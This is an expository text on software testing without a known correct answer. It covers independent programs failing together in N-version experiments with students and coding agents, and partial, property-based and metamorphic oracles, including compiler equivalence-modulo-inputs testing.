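Unlike compilers, scientific programs usually can't agree exactly. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compares nine packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to search for oil and gas, on the same input. Competing companies had developed the packages in secret but used many of the same published algorithms. Each package had around 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment exercised perhaps 150,000.

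Hatton and his colleague Andy Roberts arranged 14 published algorithms in a chain, with the output of each feeding into the next, and compared the packages' results after every step. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting. The comparison software could have had faults too, so they had two independent versions of it. The first step, which only converted the data between number formats, served as a check. All the packages agreed on it to within about 0.001%, except for errors in two packages, which their developers later confirmed.

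After that, agreement fell from six significant figures to one. The packages differed by about 8% by the fourth comparison and by around 100% at the end of the chain, where a geologist would begin to interpret the data. Some packages had also shifted the data by one or two positions, probably because of a common mistake in counting array elements, but Hatton corrected for these shifts before calculating the differences.

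None of the nine could serve as the oracle, and no single package was to blame, since different ones strayed furthest at different steps. Still, disagreement sets a minimum for the error. If $g$ is the unknown correct value, then

$$|o_1 - o_2| \leq |o_1 - g| + |o_2 - g|$$

so at least one of the two outputs must be wrong by at least half the difference between them. Agreement sets no such limit, because both outputs could be far from $g$ and close to each other.

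Hatton attributes the disagreement to software faults, for two good reasons. In several cases he reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, and each time they found a fault whose correction removed the discrepancy. An earlier study had also run one package on different computers and obtained four matching figures, so differences in hardware and compilers can't explain a drop to one matching figure. However, the developers traced only a few of the discrepancies, and some of the rest may have come from legitimate choices about how to carry out a calculation. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) describes a 2019 comparison of seafloor-mapping programs in which researchers traced some of the differences to conflicting scientific assumptions.

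Wilson also quotes Hatton and Roberts's 1994 paper on the experiment, which reported that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code and was "nonrandom". Wilson takes this to mean that programmers working on different packages made similar mistakes. Hatton is less specific, reporting that the disagreement tended to follow features in the data and that the packages' results fell into distinct clusters. Either shared mistakes or shared design choices could produce such clusters.

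Using an earlier version of the same package would not have helped much. As developers changed a package, its new results agreed with its earlier ones to only one or two significant figures. Geologists rely on two or three for some of their conclusions, and Hatton warned that differences of this size could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

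## How often do independently written programs fail together?

A pseudo-oracle misses a fault when both programs give the same wrong output, which can happen only on an input where both fail. If programs failed independently, two that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million. Supporters of N-version programming relied on this calculation. Some also argued that identical faults were so unlikely that testers could run huge numbers of tests on two versions without working out any correct outputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported an experiment that tested whether programs fail independently.

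### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking up to 100 radar echoes against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from every version.

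Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each version's 241 true-or-false results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. A version failed the test if it crashed or if any of the 241 results differed. The 28th program was a pseudo-oracle, so the comparison would have missed a fault common to all 28. Knight and Leveson pointed out that such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

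The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed:

| Versions failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

### How many coincidences to expect

Some coincident failures would happen by chance even if the versions failed independently. Let $p_i$ be the share of tests on which version $i$ failed. Under independence, the probabilities that no version fails on a given test, that exactly one fails, and that more than one fails are

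$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j), \qquad P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

The 27 versions failed 18,962 times in all, and one of them accounted for 9,656 of those failures. With the individual failure rates, the formulas give $P_0 \approx 0.981165$ and $P_1 \approx 0.018708$, which leaves $P_{\text{more}} \approx 0.000127$. In a million tests, chance alone should therefore produce about 127 coincident failures. (Knight and Leveson's published result implies a figure closer to 126, but the difference is too small to matter.)

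To see whether 1,255 could be a fluke, they calculated

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $K$ is the number with coincident failures. The denominator is the standard deviation, about 11, so independent versions would usually have produced between 104 and 148 coincident failures. Knight and Leveson obtained $z = 100.51$, which means that the real count was about 100 standard deviations too high. A $z$ of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

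A large $z$ shows that the failures were dependent, but it is a poor measure of how dependent they were, because even slight dependence produces a large $z$ given enough tests. A more informative measure is the ratio of observed coincident failures to the number independence predicts, which was ten. Most failures were still solitary, with only about a fifth of the 18,962 occurring on a test where another version also failed.

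### The same mistakes, made separately

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and roughly half of them involved two or more versions. In one case, the specification required programs to compare angles, but four programmers compared the cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, and the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, so two different angles could have cosines that counted as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests.

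Another shared fault concerned three points in a straight line. Three points lie on a line when the angle formed at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first version failed in all 37 of the cases where the second did.

A shared mistake can cause few or many coincident failures, and programs with different mistakes can also fail on the same input. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson wrote that many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated, and that some were in entirely different parts of the program.

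One explanation is error masking, which Bishop (1995) describes in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Each launch condition is true if any of many sets of echoes has a certain property, so a mistake about one set changes the answer only when no other set has the property. This happens on the same inputs for every version. Suppose these inputs make up a tenth of the total, and two versions each misjudge a set on 1% of inputs, independently of each other. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs. They fail together on 0.001%, ten times the 0.0001% expected if their failures were independent.

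Bishop suggests that the launch interceptor program could be close to a worst case for masking. But masking can't fully explain why versions fail together, because they also did so in a later NASA experiment that used a program with little scope for masking.

### The critics

In their reply, Knight and Leveson quote and answer four critics: Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. The critics argued that proper N-version programming is a rigorous process and that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise. In the critics' own experiment at UCLA, teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

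Knight and Leveson answered that this figure counted identical faults and did not measure coincident failures, which different faults can also cause. They also could find no sign that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence. Researchers including Kelly did test the 20 programs from the NASA experiment, and they rejected independence.

The criticism that the programs were of poor quality was weak. The average version in the launch interceptor experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that a longer acceptance test would have removed the faults the experiment was meant to study. They also cited a study of eight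 other programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. This would make sense if testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

The critics' objection to the scale was stronger. They thought the six-page specification left little room for variety. Knight and Leveson replied that the 64-page UCLA specification left even less, because it prescribed the algorithms and many of the intermediate results. Both programs were tiny by industry standards. Both experiments also relied on students, but it isn't clear that professionals would have done better. One participant with more than ten years' professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

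Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson had counted a failure of the whole system whenever most of its versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. They replied that a system has also failed if it can't produce an answer when it needs one. That is true of a system in operation, but two different wrong answers are useful to a tester because the disagreement reveals that something is wrong.

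### Why separate work is not enough

A year before the journal article on the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) why programs can fail together even if the programmers never communicate. In a large population of programmers who could write a given program, let $t(x)$ be the share whose version fails on input $x$, so that $t(x)$ measures how hard $x$ is. A version picked at random then fails on a random input with probability $E[t]$, the average of $t(x)$ over the inputs the program will receive.

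Now pick two versions. For a particular input $x$, the choice of one version has no influence on the other, so both fail with probability $t(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = E[t]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be $E[t]^2$, without the variance term. A variance is never negative, so on average the versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally hard.

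Suppose half of all programmers get a certain kind of input wrong, this kind makes up 1% of inputs, and everybody gets the rest right. Then

- $E[t] = 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$
- $E[t]^2 = 0.000025$
- $\mathrm{Var}(t) = 0.01 \times 0.5^2 - 0.000025 = 0.002475$
- $P(\text{both fail}) = 0.000025 + 0.002475 = 0.0025$

The versions fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because each fails only on hard inputs, and on those inputs the other version fails half the time.

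The failures are dependent because some inputs are harder than others. If all inputs were equally hard, the failures would be independent, even if each input made half of all programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected from independent coins.

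In this model, adding versions can also make failure more likely. Where $t(x)$ is 0.6, a single version fails with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three with probability 0.648, and a majority vote of five with probability 0.683. Voting helps on easier inputs, but less than it would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a system needs 17 versions to bring its probability of failure below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough with independent failures.

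All of this holds for the average pair of versions, but two particular versions may happen to fail on completely different inputs. Since testers rarely know how $t(x)$ varies, they usually can't calculate how much worse their system is than one whose versions fail independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual for this reason.

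Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that programmers develop by different methods. If $t_A(x)$ and $t_B(x)$ measure how hard an input is under methods A and B, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A t_B] = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. The versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, suppose one way of writing isLeapYear leads programmers to forget the rule about dividing by 100, and another leads them to forget the exception for 400. The first kind of program gets 1900 wrong and the second gets 2000 wrong, but no year makes both fail.

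Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to protect a nuclear reactor. Some pairs of faults never caused a coincident failure, because one program's wrong answer was always 1 and the other's was always 0. If the correct answer was 0, only the first program could be wrong. Nobody had planned this, and it is hard to know beforehand which methods will make different inputs difficult for different teams. Bishop found that changing the programming language, an obvious candidate, had little effect on how often programmers made the same mistakes.

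### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Coding agents are language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch interceptor specification to five agent systems, which ran a total of 23 models. They asked each model for a program in each of three languages: Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests.

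Ron and colleagues ran these 48 versions on a million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program of their own. Twenty-seven versions never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed together, whereas only 115 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently ($z = 29.20$).

Most of the trouble came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program has to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

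Using different languages and agents gave little protection against this mistake. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Among all pairs of faulty versions, 121 did, which is possible only if 16 of the 21 faulty versions shared a single set of failing inputs.

Ron and colleagues attribute the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This explanation fits one of the smaller problems, in which some versions measured an angle from the other side. The two measurements agree in exact arithmetic but differ at limited precision, much as the students' cosines did. The circle error looks more like an ordinary mistake in geometry. It is unclear how far the results apply to other programs, since the experiment used one specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and language. The models may have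 learned the same mistakes from shared training data.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority result in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures each, so the improvement over them was modest.

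Of the three-version groups, 11,844 never failed. In 10,296 of these, at least two versions had no failures, so the vote was bound to be correct. In the other 1,548, at least two versions were faulty, but voting still corrected every failure.

### How much of the possible gain does voting achieve?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much broader set of tasks. They had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, using three prompt styles. They chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs they compared failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input,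 the share rose to 72%.

They then measured how much of the benefit of voting this dependence destroys. For a group of versions, let $R_1$ be the average reliability of its members, $R_{\text{vote}}$ the reliability of their majority vote, and $R_{\text{ind}}$ the reliability the vote would have if the members failed independently. Added up over many groups, the share of the possible gain that voting achieves is

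$$\frac{\sum (R_{\text{vote}} - R_1)}{\sum (R_{\text{ind}} - R_1)}$$

A value of 1 means voting works as well as it would if the versions failed independently, and 0 means voting gives no benefit. The result was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. When all the versions came from the same model, it fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped. In absolute terms, reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

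No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 by itself, while the best pairing reached 0.97. Adding weaker versions to a strong one can therefore make the result worse. Voting can still be useful, because a developer may not know which model is best for a new task.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, many programs counted through a long series of steps where a short formula would have worked, and ran out of time on large inputs. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four of the models. In another problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on the same bad shortcut. Shared faults like these would weaken any test that takes the majority answer of several model-written programs as the expected output.

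The independence baseline in this study assumes that every test is equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues list this as a limitation, and analysed edge cases separately to reduce its effect. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, however, unequal difficulty is what makes separately written programs fail together, so removing its effect completely would remove much of the dependence the study was meant to measure. The study also left out the largest models, which is a more serious limitation. Its stronger models had more distinctive failures than its weaker ones, so newer models may gain more from being combined. However, the agents that made the circle error used more recent models and still failed in the same way.

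### What a pseudo-oracle would miss

These experiments count every coincident failure, whether or not the wrong outputs match. Since a pseudo-oracle misses only those that match, the rate of coincident failures is an upper bound on the rate of misses:

$$P(\text{both wrong and } o_1 = o_2) \leq P(\text{both wrong})$$

The two sides of the bound are equal if the only output is true or false. Comparing all 241 launch interceptor results should miss fewer failures than the bound allows.

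We can estimate the bound from Knight and Leveson's counts. A test on which $k$ versions fail counts as $k(k-1)/2$ joint failures, one for each pair of failing versions. The million tests produced 4,550 joint failures, an average of about 13 for each of the 351 possible pairs of versions. The average version failed 702 times. So if a tester had picked one version at random as the program under test and another as the pseudo-oracle, the pseudo-oracle would also have been wrong on about 1.8% of the inputs where the program under test was wrong. Comparing their outputs would have exposed at least 98% of the failures.

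That is a far better result than one might expect from the $z$ of 100, but it is an average, and some pairs were very bad. If a tester had compared the version that failed 37 times on points in a straight line with the version that failed 231 times, all 37 failures could have gone unnoticed. The risk was much greater among the coding agents' programs. A tester who took one of the 16 matching versions as the program under test and picked a pseudo-oracle from the other 47 would have had a 32% chance of choosing one that failed on exactly the same inputs. An answer about the circle is either true or false, so two wrong answers for the same input would match, and the comparison would probably have revealed nothing.

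Testers care more about faults than about individual failures, and in experiments, comparing programs has had mixed success at finding faults. When researchers repeated the reactor project's tests by comparing three programs, they found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Comparing versions of the launch interceptor program revealed 18 of 27 faults, and comparing versions of another program revealed 123 of 270. According to Bishop, other methods did no better on the last two programs, and they took more work on the launch interceptor.

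The lower scores may be partly due to how the researchers counted detected faults. In the reactor project, they investigated all three programs after any disagreement. In the other two experiments, they counted a fault as found only if the correct programs outvoted the faulty one, so they recorded a fault shared by two of the three versions as a miss even though the outputs had disagreed.

### Several versions or one good one?

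Developers who can afford three versions could instead spend the money on improving one. Les Hatton, who had compared the seismic packages, argued for three versions in a 1997 article. He accepted that versions don't fail independently, but argued that a majority vote of three ordinary versions would still be more reliable than the best single version the same effort could produce. He also expected this advantage to grow as the required reliability increased.

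Using the launch interceptor data, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that the average group of three versions failed 19 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold. A 19-fold improvement is still substantial, and a developer might struggle to improve a single program that much for three times the cost.

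Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the advantage always grows with reliability. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst launch interceptor versions one at a time and recalculated the ratio. It fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after 15, which broadly supports Hatton. The NASA data, from tests under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, suggested the opposite. Voting reduced failures only about twofold in the condition where single versions were most reliable. The largest reduction was 64-fold, in a condition where single versions failed more than a hundred times as often.

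Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They concluded that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, so developers can't assume that several versions will always be the better investment. A longer review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

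Bishop approaches the choice as a gamble. If a version is free of faults with probability $p$, then at least two out of three are free of faults with probability

$$p^2(3 - 2p)$$

For $p = 0.5$ this is also 0.5, so three versions are no better than one. For $p = 0.9$ it is 0.972, which cuts the risk from 10% to 2.8%. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the vote always fails when two versions are faulty, even if their faults are different. But it also assumes that $p$ is the same for a single version as for each of the three, whereas the developers of a single version could spend the money they save on more testing. And if the specification is wrong, all three versions will be wrong too. Bishop concludes that several versions are most trustworthy when each one is already likely to be free of faults.

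For the most critical systems, experiments can't settle the dispute over independence. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their versions failed often enough to produce coincident failures. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, a coincident failure would occur about once in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate were a thousand times as high, or once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century and would most likely not see one.

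## What can a tester check without knowing the right answer?

A second program takes work to write and can repeat the mistakes of the first. Even without one, a tester can recognise many wrong outputs by using checks called partial oracles. Weyuker gave the example of a program that calculates a large company's total assets. A tester can reject a result of $300 without knowing the correct figure, but a result of $300 million is plausible and could still be wrong.

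Sometimes a tester can replace a vague sense of what is plausible with exact limits. Another of Weyuker's examples is the sine of 42°, which must lie between 0.6657 and 0.7071. The upper limit is the sine of 45°, because the sine rises with the angle up to 90°. For the lower limit, draw a straight line between the known values at 30° and 45°. The sine curve bulges above this line, so

$$\sin 42^\circ > 0.5 + \frac{42-30}{45-30}\,(0.7071-0.5) \approx 0.6657$$

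The correct value is 0.6691. A program that returns 0.66 or 0.72 is certainly wrong, but one that returns 0.70 passes.

Let $C$ be a check that every correct output passes, so that $G(a) \Rightarrow C(a)$. Such a check is complete, but it is unsound if any wrong output also passes. Combining several of these checks never causes a false alarm, because a correct output passes all of them. A tester can therefore keep adding checks to catch more wrong outputs, provided that each one holds for every correct output. The limits on the sine meet this condition because they follow from geometry. The objection to $300 may not, because it relies on what the tester knows about the company, and some shell companies do own that little.

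### Assertions and invariants

A program that calculates both sines and cosines should satisfy $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x = 1$ for every angle. If a fault affects only one of the two functions, this check will usually catch it. But a programmer may have calculated the cosine from the sine, as $\sqrt{1-\sin^2 x}$, to save work. Then the check can pass even when the sine is wrong. For example, if the program wrongly returns 0.6 for the sine of 42°, it returns 0.8 for the cosine, and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The check also passes if the program treats degrees as radians, since the identity holds for any angle. Checking that the sine of 42° lies between 0.6657 and 0.7071 would expose both faults.

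Rounding can cause the opposite problem, where a true theorem fails in practice. Archimedes found bounds on pi by drawing polygons inside and outside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, half the perimeter of a polygon inside it is always less than pi. Let $t_n$ be the squared length of one side of a regular polygon with $n$ sides. Then

$$t_{2n} = 2 - \sqrt{4 - t_n}, \qquad \text{half the perimeter} = \frac{n\sqrt{t_n}}{2}$$

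Starting from a hexagon, for which $t_6 = 1$, a program that rounds every intermediate result to six decimal places gives these lower bounds:

| Sides | Program's result | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 3.140976 | 3.141032 |
| 192 | 3.141696 | 3.141452 |
| 384 | 3.143232 | 3.141558 |

At 192 sides the lower bound is larger than pi, and at 384 it is larger than 22/7, Archimedes' upper bound. The program follows the formula correctly, so a tester will not find a coding mistake. By 192 sides, the squared length of a side is 0.001071, which has only four significant digits, and multiplying by the number of sides magnifies the error.

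Programmers can put checks like these inside a program as assertions, conditions that the program tests whenever it reaches a particular line. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested that developers write assertions for testers to check. An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout a run. For example, a stack must never contain fewer than zero items.

Tools can also propose invariants. Daikon, for example, runs a program many times and keeps the conditions that no run violated. As with a regression oracle, its output may include the effects of an existing fault as if they were intended behaviour. Somebody has to remove the incorrect invariants, which are hard to recognize. In one experiment with Java programs, people misclassified half of them.

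### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a tester states a property that should hold for every valid input, and a tool checks it on many generated ones. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express the aim as

$$\forall x \in X: \mathit{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the program, $P$ is the property, and $\mathit{pre}(x)$ means that $x$ is a valid input. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the tool samples them. If an input violates the property, the tool looks for a smaller one that also does, which makes the fault easier to find.

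A tester can check a sorting program by verifying that the output is in order and contains exactly the same elements as the input. Checking the order alone is not enough, because a program that loses elements or always returns an empty list can pass. Together, the two properties determine whether the output is correct, but few programs have properties that fully determine correctness.

Naziri and colleagues studied a language-model agent that reads a program's code and documentation, proposes properties, writes the tests and investigates the failures. They ran it on ten widely used programs, including compilers and databases, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of these bugs. Of the remaining 136 reports, the programs' maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the rest. Most of the bugs produced wrong results that only a property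 like the agent's could have detected.

The agent's own bug reports are less reliable than this suggests, at least with an older model. In an earlier evaluation on Python packages, it reported 984 failures as likely bugs. Its developers reviewed 50 of them, taken from the 80% that a language model ranked highest, and judged 28 to be real bugs.

In the newer study, the documentation stated the property being checked for 78% of the tests. Even a documented property can be hard to check if the program doesn't display the relevant behaviour. For example, Cronie, which runs commands at scheduled times, shows little about how it has interpreted a line of its schedule. One test could check this only by exceeding one of Cronie's limits.

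### Metamorphic testing

Some properties concern several runs of a program. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers usually do nothing more with a test once it has passed. They proposed using its input and output to construct new tests, and called this metamorphic testing. It works as follows:

1. Run the program on an input, the source test.
2. Change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output.
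3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. Check that the two outputs are related as predicted. This is the metamorphic relation.

One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map without one-way streets. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether a route is the shortest. However, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results.

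They gave the program a fault. Whenever it finds another way to reach a point, it records the new distance without checking whether the old one was shorter. Suppose A and B are 5 km apart, A and C are 1 km apart, and C and B are 10 km apart. Starting from A, the faulty program first records 5 km for B. It then visits C, the nearest point, and replaces the 5 with 1 + 10 = 11. Starting from B, it reaches A directly and returns 5. The two results should be equal, so at least one of them is wrong. The tester can see this without knowing the true distance, but can't tell from the relation alone which result is wrong.

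A source test that gives the correct output can still help reveal a fault. Chen and colleagues tested a program that searches for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. A fault made it skip one element whenever it moved to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly found 25 in sixth place. The new tests searched for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, which should be in fifth and seventh place, but the program reported that neither was in the list.

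Relations don't have to involve arithmetic. Barr and colleagues describe one for search engines, where a search for pages that match either of two queries should return at least as many results as a search for just one of them.

### Relations that wrong programs also satisfy

A program $p$ that calculates the exponential function $e^a$ should satisfy $p(a)\,p(-a) = 1$. For example, $p(0.3)$ times $p(-0.3)$ should be 1. But a program that calculates $2^a$ also passes, because $2^{0.3} \times 2^{-0.3} = 1$. Adding the check $p(1) = e$ exposes it, since it returns 2 instead of about 2.718. Other wrong programs can still pass both checks:

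| Program calculates | $p(a)\,p(-a)=1$ | $p(1)=e$ | $p(a+b)=p(a)\,p(b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^a$ (correct) | passes | passes | passes |
| $2^a$ | passes | fails | passes |
| $e^{a^3}$ | passes | passes | fails |
| $1 + a + a^2/2$ | fails | fails | fails |

The last program uses only the first three terms of an infinite series for $e^a$, which is a more likely mistake than cubing the exponent. For this program, $p(a)\,p(-a) = 1 + a^4/4$ instead of 1. At $a = 0.3$ the product is 1.002, which a tester might put down to rounding, but at $a = 2$ it is 5. The choice of input can matter as much as the choice of relation.

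Like the relation for sines and cosines, $e^a \times e^{-a} = 1$ can be useless as a check. If the programmer calculates $e^{-a}$ as $1/e^a$, the product is 1 however wrong $e^a$ is.

A relation is useful only if the program's likely faults would violate it. Before relying on one, a tester should list some plausible wrong programs and see which would pass. The row for $2^a$ shows why checking one fixed value can be more useful than adding another relation, since no relation in the table distinguishes between bases.

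Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested models that describe a planning problem in equations so that a standard program can find the cheapest or most profitable plan. Each number's role in the problem determines how changing it must affect the best plan. For instance, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse. Li and Hai also worked out mathematically which faults these relations would miss.

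None of their relations can detect a model that multiplies its whole objective by a positive constant, such as by counting cents instead of dollars. This fault is harmless because the best plan stays the same. A unit error in a single number is more serious. Suppose a buyer needs 10 kg of flour, which costs $3 per kg from supplier A and $5 from supplier B, so the lowest cost is $30. A faulty model confuses kilograms with pounds and multiplies A's price by 2.2. This raises A's price to $6.60, so the model's plan is to buy everything from B for $50. Raising either price never lowers the model's total, so it passes any check based on price increases. But if the tester swaps the two prices, the total falls from $50 to $30, when it should stay the same.

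Li and Hai call their tests sound, though in Barr and colleagues' terminology they are complete. The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models, while an earlier method raised one for 54.9% of them. That method drastically reduced a capacity, such as the number of available trucks, and rejected the model if the result changed by less than 5%. But a correct model's result may hardly change if the company has more trucks than it needs. Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error.

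The guarantee depends on knowing the role of each number. When a language model had to work out the roles from a written description, the tests rejected some optimization models that gave the right optimal value. Only 23.2% of these rejections came from real defects in a model's structure, and most of the others came from misread roles.

### Deleting code that never runs

Metamorphic testing has been particularly productive with compilers. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su (2014) delete code that a program doesn't execute on a given input, so the program's result for that input should stay the same.

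Suppose isLeapYear first checks whether a year is divisible by 4 and returns false if it isn't. When it runs on 2023, it never reaches the rules about 100 and 400, so a tester can delete those rules and the result must still be false. The shortened program gives the wrong answer for 1900, but that doesn't matter because the tester won't run it on that year.

Two programs $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent modulo a set of inputs $I$ if $P(i) = Q(i)$ for every $i$ in $I$. Write $\mathrm{Comp}(P)$ for the compiler's translation of $P$. A correct compiler must then satisfy

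$$\mathrm{Comp}(P)(i) = \mathrm{Comp}(Q)(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in I$$

The compiler has no information about which inputs the tester will use, so it must translate each program correctly for every possible input. Deleting code from a program changes how the compiler optimises it, which can expose faults in those optimisations.

One of the original programs came from GCC's test suite and worked with every compiler that Le and colleagues tried. It contained a function that checked ten values and stopped the program if any was wrong. All the values were right, so the instructions to stop never ran. After Le and colleagues' tool, Orion, deleted some of those instructions, the function was short enough for the LLVM project's compiler, Clang, to copy it into the main program. One of Clang's optimisations then combined several small values into a single read from memory, and another treated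 that read as invalid and left out the instructions that should have set the values.

In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 separate bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were wrong translations, 33 were crashes, and 19 made the compiler hang or run very slowly. None of the original programs had triggered a bug before the deletions.

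All but four of the reports came from programs that Csmith had generated. Csmith had already found about 40 wrong translations in GCC over several years. Orion found 46 in much less time, after the developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith exposed. Orion also needed only about 1,500 lines of code, compared with at least 30,000 for Csmith, although it relied on Csmith for most of its test programs.

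This method needs only one compiler, whereas differential testing needs at least two. However, it can miss a fault that affects the original and shortened programs in the same way. Orion took its expected output from the original program, compiled without optimisation, so a test passed if both programs gave the same wrong output.

The relation also fails if the deleted code did run. The tool that recorded which lines had run sometimes marked a whole loop as unused when only part of it was, so Orion checked that nothing inside a loop had run before deleting the loop. Orion and its successor Athena, which inserts code as well as deleting it, change only code that doesn't run. *Finding compiler bugs via live code mutation* (Sun, Le and Su, 2016) extended the method to code that runs.

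### Can language models find the relations?

Finding good relations has always been the main obstacle to metamorphic testing, because it requires knowing the subject as well as the program. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies, some of which used language models to propose relations. In an early study of nine systems, many of ChatGPT's proposals were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a later study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could discover relations that human testers had overlooked, but they also proposed some that sounded plausible and were incorrect.

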